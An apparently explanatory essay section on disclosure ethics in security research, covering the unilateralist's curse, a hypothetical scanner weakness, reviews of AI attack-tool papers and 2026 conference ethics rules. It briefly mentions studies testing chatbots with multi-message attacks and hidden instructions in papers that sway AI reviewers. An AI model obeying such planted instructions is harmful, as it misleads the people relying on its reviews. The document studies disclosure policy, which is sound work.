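So far, the university team has made every decision about the scanner on its own. But a team can reason carefully and still be wrong, and other teams may have found the same weakness. If ten teams have found it and each decides alone, the 400 files become public as soon as one team releases them, even if the other nine think that is a mistake.

### The unilateralist's curse

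Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when each member of a group can do something alone that affects everyone. All of them want to do good, but each misjudges the consequences a little. Since any one of them can act, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

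Suppose releasing the files would do more harm than good, and each of the ten teams has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one team releases the files is about 65%. For *N* teams, each with error probability *p*, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. At the same 10% error rate, it would be about 41% with five teams and 88% with 20.

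Nobody in this calculation is selfish, and Bostrom and colleagues assume that people overestimate the benefits as often as they underestimate them. But researchers gain reputation and jobs from publishing, so they probably err more often on the side of publishing, which makes the problem worse.

One of the paper's historical examples is the publication of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism. Until the late 1970s, people thought only four governments knew the mechanism, and all four had kept it secret. The staff of the *Progressive* magazine then pieced it together and published it, because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than helping other countries build the bomb would. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong.

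The curse is also a reason for a researcher who says "others already know" to hesitate before publishing. If several honest teams found the scanner's weakness earlier and none of them published it, their silence is some evidence that publishing is a bad idea, though only weak evidence if they kept quiet because they feared a lawsuit or had signed a vendor's confidentiality terms.

The 65% figure depends heavily on the teams' errors being independent. If all ten teams relied on the same belief, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release would be 10% however many teams there were. In practice, researchers borrow one another's reasoning. *AMT-X* (2026), which tests chatbots with attacks spread over several messages, gives nearly the same reason as Owiredu-Ashley for not notifying developers, namely that the general weakness was already known. It offers details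 to affected developers on request but doesn't name those developers, so they may not know to ask.

### Correcting for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. The simplest way to apply it is to compare evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But teams that find a weakness may not know about one another, and telling others about it can itself be the risky step.

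A team can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone, by assuming that it is the most optimistic team and asking whether it would still publish. In one version of the model, which measures benefit in standard deviations of the estimation errors, a person deciding alone should act if the estimated benefit is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 if two people could act and to 1 if four could. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues on similar grounds that not all agents are subject to the curse, because rational ones allow for their own fallibility and so act more cautiously.

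Alternatively, the teams could vote. If each of ten teams has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe, the chance that six or more do so is only about 1 in 7,000. But if the teams always make the same mistakes, the chance is still 10%, because a vote can't correct a mistake that every team makes.

The choice of voters also matters, because ten research teams might all value publication more than hospitals do. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that including everyone affected by the decision may be morally better, but they leave the question open. Letting thousands of hospitals vote on secret files would also come close to publishing the files.

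### When one party can block a useful finding

The same arithmetic applies when any one party can stop a release. Suppose publishing the 40% miss rate would do more good than harm, but ten parties must all agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one blocks it is again about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example.

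A vendor can suppress a finding on its own if its terms forbid publication without its consent. Its errors in deciding what to publish would probably lean toward suppression, because bad news about its scanner reduces sales.

Suppose instead that an independent coordinator had to approve any release by the ten teams, and that it too had a 10% chance of judging wrongly, independently of the teams. A harmful release would then happen only if both the coordinator and at least one team were wrong, so its chance would fall from 65% to 6.5%. But the coordinator would also block 10% of useful releases. Without it, a useful finding would stay secret only if all ten teams misjudged it, a chance of one in ten billion.

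This trade is easier to justify for some levels of detail than for others. Nobody can take back the 400 files once they are released, but a team that wrongly withholds them can still release them later. Publishing the miss rate is just as irreversible, but it helps attackers very little, so a veto over it would prevent little harm and could keep hospitals uninformed.

History is some evidence against conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks and dissidents often brought about what people now regard as progress, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against the principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong.

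Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They add that other pressures may have made people too reluctant to act alone, in which case the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. Security researchers face such pressures too, including legal threats and confidentiality agreements. So although independent decisions push a group toward publishing too much, it doesn't follow that security researchers as a whole publish too much.

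### How researchers justify release

In practice, the researchers usually decide. For their 2025 review, Happe and Cito began with surveys of the field, traced the research back to two early papers, and looked for later papers that cited either one. This gave them 16 papers on 15 prototypes of AI attack tools. They read the papers separately and then compared their classifications.

The most common argument for publication, made in 60% of cases, was that defenders must prepare. Three papers said their prototype was not yet sophisticated enough for real use. The information-asymmetry argument usually relies on the premise that attackers already use such models, but only two papers cited evidence of this. Even that evidence wouldn't show that attackers had anything as good as the tool in the paper. Only one paper mentioned an ethics board.

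Happe and Cito also found that a paper's results and its ethics section could give different impressions of how powerful its tool was. One paper reported that AI models using its tool fully succeeded at complex attacks in 5 of 10 test networks and at least partly in 9. Its ethics section said that the tool could do only limited harm because it had just five exploits. The authors may have believed both statements, but researchers have an incentive to make their results sound impressive and to play down the risks.

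Researchers with similar tools have reached opposite decisions. Fang and colleagues withheld the detailed steps of their attacks because they thought publishing them would do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues released their code so that others could reproduce and extend the work. When researchers disagree like this, the less cautious ones determine what becomes public.

The review covers only 16 papers, three of which Happe and Cito wrote or co-wrote. They favored releasing general attack tools and thought human supervision, not secrecy, was the answer to the growing independence of AI agents. A year later, in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, they and Jasmin Wachter pointed out that supervision prevents accidents but not crimes, because a criminal can approve the attack. They also wrote that if a tool helps attackers significantly more than defenders, the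 ethical course would be to withhold it. Researchers who change their minds in this way can't recall code they have already released.

The most common precaution in the reviewed papers was an isolated test environment, which 53% described. Happe and Cito note that this typically protects the researchers' own systems but not necessarily anyone else's. Only three papers advised defenders on detecting such attacks or built a tool that suggested repairs.

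The review covers AI tools that attack computer systems, not evaluations of weaknesses in AI security tools. Someone who builds a general attack tool and tries it on a simulated network may have no vendor to warn, whereas a team that tests a scanner knows which company made it.

Papers that evaluate weaknesses may also justify publication only briefly. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tests whether hidden instructions in a scientific paper can sway an AI system that reviews it. Its ethics statement says that the benefit of informing the community about specific models' weaknesses outweighs the limited information an adversary would gain. The hiding technique came from earlier published work, which supports the claim that an adversary would learn little, but the statement doesn't estimate how much anyone would gain.

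### What conferences required in 2026

Computer security researchers publish much of their work at a few large conferences, whose reviewers can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The engineering association IEEE and the computing associations USENIX and ACM run three of the leading ones.

| 2026 conference | Ethics section | When authors must tell the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Before submission, unless they have convincing reasons to wait |
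| IEEE Security and Privacy | Required, but can say "None" | By the deadline for replying to reviewers |
| ACM CCS | Required if the paper raises ethical concerns | Follows USENIX's guidance |

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) had the most detailed rules. Authors had to consider everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, and explain separately why they had decided to do the work and why they had decided to publish it. They could not justify these decisions just by saying that earlier papers had done the same, and they were not supposed to decide first and then look for a supporting argument. USENIX also told authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish finished research.

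IEEE strongly recommended telling vendors before submission, but its final deadline for doing so came roughly three months later. ACM's *Call for Papers* advised authors to include the ethics section if they were unsure whether their paper raised ethical concerns.

Under these rules, a team that says it found no new vulnerability, as *AMT-X* and Owiredu-Ashley do, can argue that it has nothing to disclose. The university team could make the same argument about a 40% miss rate, though IEEE's rule includes "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems".

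A bigger limitation is that reviewers may judge a paper too dangerous to publish when it is already public, because USENIX and IEEE both let authors post papers online during review. The prospect of rejection could still make authors more careful beforehand, especially those who need the conference for their careers.

Conferences can also push authors toward releasing more. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, USENIX will reject papers whose authors don't publicly share their data and code. The 2026 call allows exceptions, such as keeping an attack method from adversaries until defenses are in place, but authors have to justify them. The university team would therefore have to explain why it was withholding the 400 files, which it could do without explanation in a field that has no such policy.

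In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied how ethical review works at four leading security conferences. They analyzed 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 researchers, including people who had run such reviews. At three of the conferences, reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics committee, and one or two committee members then examine it and question the authors. The committee can recommend rejection, but the program chairs decide. The fourth conference, ACM CCS, leaves ethical review to the chairs of its subject areas.

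USENIX Security first required an ethics section in 2025 and rejected more than 20% of the papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. This shows that conferences will enforce a formal rule, but not that they can recognize a dangerous paper. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees also warned that too many rules would lead authors to comply mechanically, for example by having a language model write the section. Ben Stock, one of the study's authors, was also a program chair of USENIX Security 2026, so the study is partly an insider's account.

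The conferences' rules have since diverged further. For 2027, USENIX (2026) strongly encourages the ethics section but no longer requires it, though it may still reject papers on ethical grounds. IEEE now asks researchers who present new tools or attacks to discuss whether and how people could use them for harm. A team that dislikes one conference's rules can submit to another, so the most permissive leading conference may set the standard.

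Reviewers also hold unpublished findings. In January 2026 ACM (2026) announced that intruders had downloaded about 500 files submitted to CCS. HotCRP's *Security notice* (2026), from the makers of the review software, explains that any author could download documents from any submission, but could not choose which documents. Giving more people a say in a decision therefore creates more places where a finding can leak.

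### What each decider knows and wants

| Decider | Knows best | Gains from release | Gains from silence | When it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | How the weakness works and how hard it was to find | Reputation and jobs | Less risk of blame or a lawsuit | At discovery |
| Conference reviewers | Similar research | A more interesting conference | Less controversy | At submission, sometimes after the paper is online |
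| Vendors | The product, its customers and possible fixes | Warned customers and a name for openness | Sales and more time | When someone reports the weakness |
| Independent coordinators | Other reports and other affected vendors | Better-protected users | Vendors' cooperation | When someone asks for help |
| Governments | Sometimes, what attackers are doing | Safer public services | Less alarm, and possibly a weakness to use themselves | Often late, or in advance through general laws |

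The claim that attackers already know about a weakness usually comes from the researchers publishing it, who are badly placed to check. A chatbot's developer can search its records for the same jailbreak, and a government may have intelligence about what criminals or foreign states are using. But the developer may keep quiet to avoid admitting that attackers have been getting through, and an intelligence agency may keep quiet to avoid revealing how it knows. An agency that breaks into foreign systems might even want the weakness left unfixed.

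Governments can also restrict publication by law, but general laws can hinder useful research. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added software for breaking into computers to their list to keep attack tools from spreading. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* describes how this hindered ordinary research, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders. The rule also made it harder to report weaknesses to the people who could fix them. After researchers and companies protested, the United States declined to apply the rule as written, and the countries narrowed it.

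The same paper suggests review boards, modeled on the oversight of dangerous biology, that would assess a new security model before its makers publish it. Existing university ethics boards are a poor substitute because they mostly protect research participants, and USENIX doesn't expect the boards to understand security research well. Hantke and colleagues add that many countries have no such ethics boards.

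A specialist board could intervene before a paper went online, which conference reviewers often can't do. But a strict board at one university would not restrain a team at another. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about national laws, since the country with the most favorable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. Biology has some protection because a laboratory is expensive to set up, whereas almost anyone can afford to use an AI model.

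An independent coordinator has fewer conflicts of interest than the researchers or the vendor, and it can compare reports from teams that don't know about one another. If it sets a deadline, as CERT/CC does, the vendor can't block publication by not answering. The proposed clearinghouse for jailbreaks would work similarly. But a coordinator may be too busy to take the case, and its power depends mostly on whether researchers are willing to listen to it.

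The university team could therefore decide for itself whether to publish the miss rate, after giving the vendor a chance to point out errors, and agree in advance to release the files only if CERT/CC approves. That would guard against the team underestimating the risk of releasing the files, without letting anyone else block a warning to the hospitals. The hospitals would still have no say, although they and their patients would suffer most from a mistake. Before deciding about the files, CERT/CC could confidentially ask a few hospitals how long they would need to add a second scanner.
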